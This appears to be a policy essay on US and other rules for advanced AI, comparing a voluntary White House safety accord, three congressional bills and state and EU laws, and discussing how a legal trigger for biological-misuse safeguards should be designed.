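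The US federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models for risks that include biological and chemical threats, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

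The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws and that President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the signatories later agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against, and the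 audits themselves have no deadline. Neither Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, nor any Chinese developer has signed.

Three proposals before Congress would create legal duties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and who sets the standard:

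- **The FRONTIER Act**, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original bill had Republican sponsors and, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones.
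- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent organisations, but a company would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

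Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest measure, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace of releases, several generations of models could come out before the government's ordinary standards applied, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

The table shows what each measure would do about biological misuse.

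| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Testing | A particular safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Required | Companies describe their own tests | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | Required | Companies describe their own tests | None |
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement since August | Required, partly to regulators only | Required | Companies must reduce the risk but choose how |
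| White House accord | Voluntary | Reports to the company's board | Promised, with an outside auditor | Internal controls of the company's choice |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | Required | Required, by independent organisations | No binding federal standard |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Required as part of approval | Required, by independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Required | Required, by government evaluators | Government standards, which could include one |

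None of the measures in force would prevent a company from removing its biology classifier to save money, the failure Amodei warned about in January. EU rules come closest, because the Commission could object that the company was no longer reducing the risk. The SAFE AI Act could go further if the regulator chose to write a standard for biological safeguards.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

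The US government has shown that it can act without a new law. In June 2026, it responded to evidence that a safeguard had failed by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using the models. It later lifted the controls.

The risk at issue was probably hacking rather than biological weapons. Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws had made such models a matter of national security that spring, and Fable 5 was already sending almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Foreign users still lost access to the model for every purpose, including biology, because of a failure in one field.

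The episode helps show what a legal trigger needs. The government acted within days, far faster than any of the bills could have passed. But export controls didn't match the problem very well, since a weak safeguard is weak for Americans too. They also gave Anthropic no published standard for getting the restriction lifted. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, putting the administration's current approach into law. If so, a written approval process would at least make similar decisions easier to predict and challenge.

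### What a legal trigger has to specify

A law that tells companies to act when a model becomes "dangerous" would leave all the difficult decisions to whoever enforces it. A usable trigger has to specify five things in advance.

A binding law first has to define the risk narrowly. "Biological misuse" could cover most of virology, and the broad block on Fable 5 showed how much harmless work a loose definition can catch. A better definition would specify who gets the help, what kind of weapon it is for, and which other sources of help it is compared with. Known and novel weapons probably need separate triggers, because the users, tests and suitable safeguards differ.

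Legislators then have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the right amount depends on the response. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous model would cause $40 billion a year in expected harm, and classifiers would prevent half of that and cost the industry $500 million a year. Requiring classifiers is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2.5 per cent. Keeping the model off the market would prevent the other half but cost $10 billion a year in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 per cent. A single standard of proof would be wrong for at least one of these responses.

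In biology, this favours a lower standard of evidence for requiring safeguards than for banning models. The law could require classifiers on any closed model unless independent tests showed that it fell well short of the threshold. To block a model that already had good safeguards, the government would need positive evidence of risk, such as a trial that found a large practical effect or expert testers repeatedly getting past the safeguards. The present evidence could support the first rule for the strongest models, but it would not support a general ban on releasing them.

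Somebody has to judge that evidence, and each candidate has a weakness. Companies know their models best but want to sell them. Private evaluators may be too lenient with the companies that pay them, although a shared fund and random assignment, as Anthropic's framework suggests, would reduce that problem. A government agency can see classified information about threats but may face political pressure. The agency's decisions would be easier to trust if a court could review them quickly and Congress required it to treat equally capable models alike.

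A company should have to strengthen a classifier that is too easy to get past, and if the classifier misses some of the traffic, the company should have to screen that traffic too. A legal performance standard should therefore cover both how well a safeguard resists expert attack and how much of the traffic it checks. Neither measure would work for an open-weight model, so its developer would have to meet its obligations before publishing the weights, for example by filtering the training data or withholding the model.

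The law also has to say how a restriction ends. Frazier's expiry dates would force legislators to look at new evidence, but if a whole law expires during a political deadlock, a needed safeguard could disappear with it. A safer design would keep the regulator's authority permanent but let each technical requirement lapse after, say, two years unless the regulator renews it based on current evidence. Under Anthropic's framework, a temporary emergency order would similarly end after a set period unless a court upheld it. A company should also be able to ask for an early review when a good trial shows that its model doesn't pose the risk in question, or when equally capable open-weight models have made the restriction pointless.
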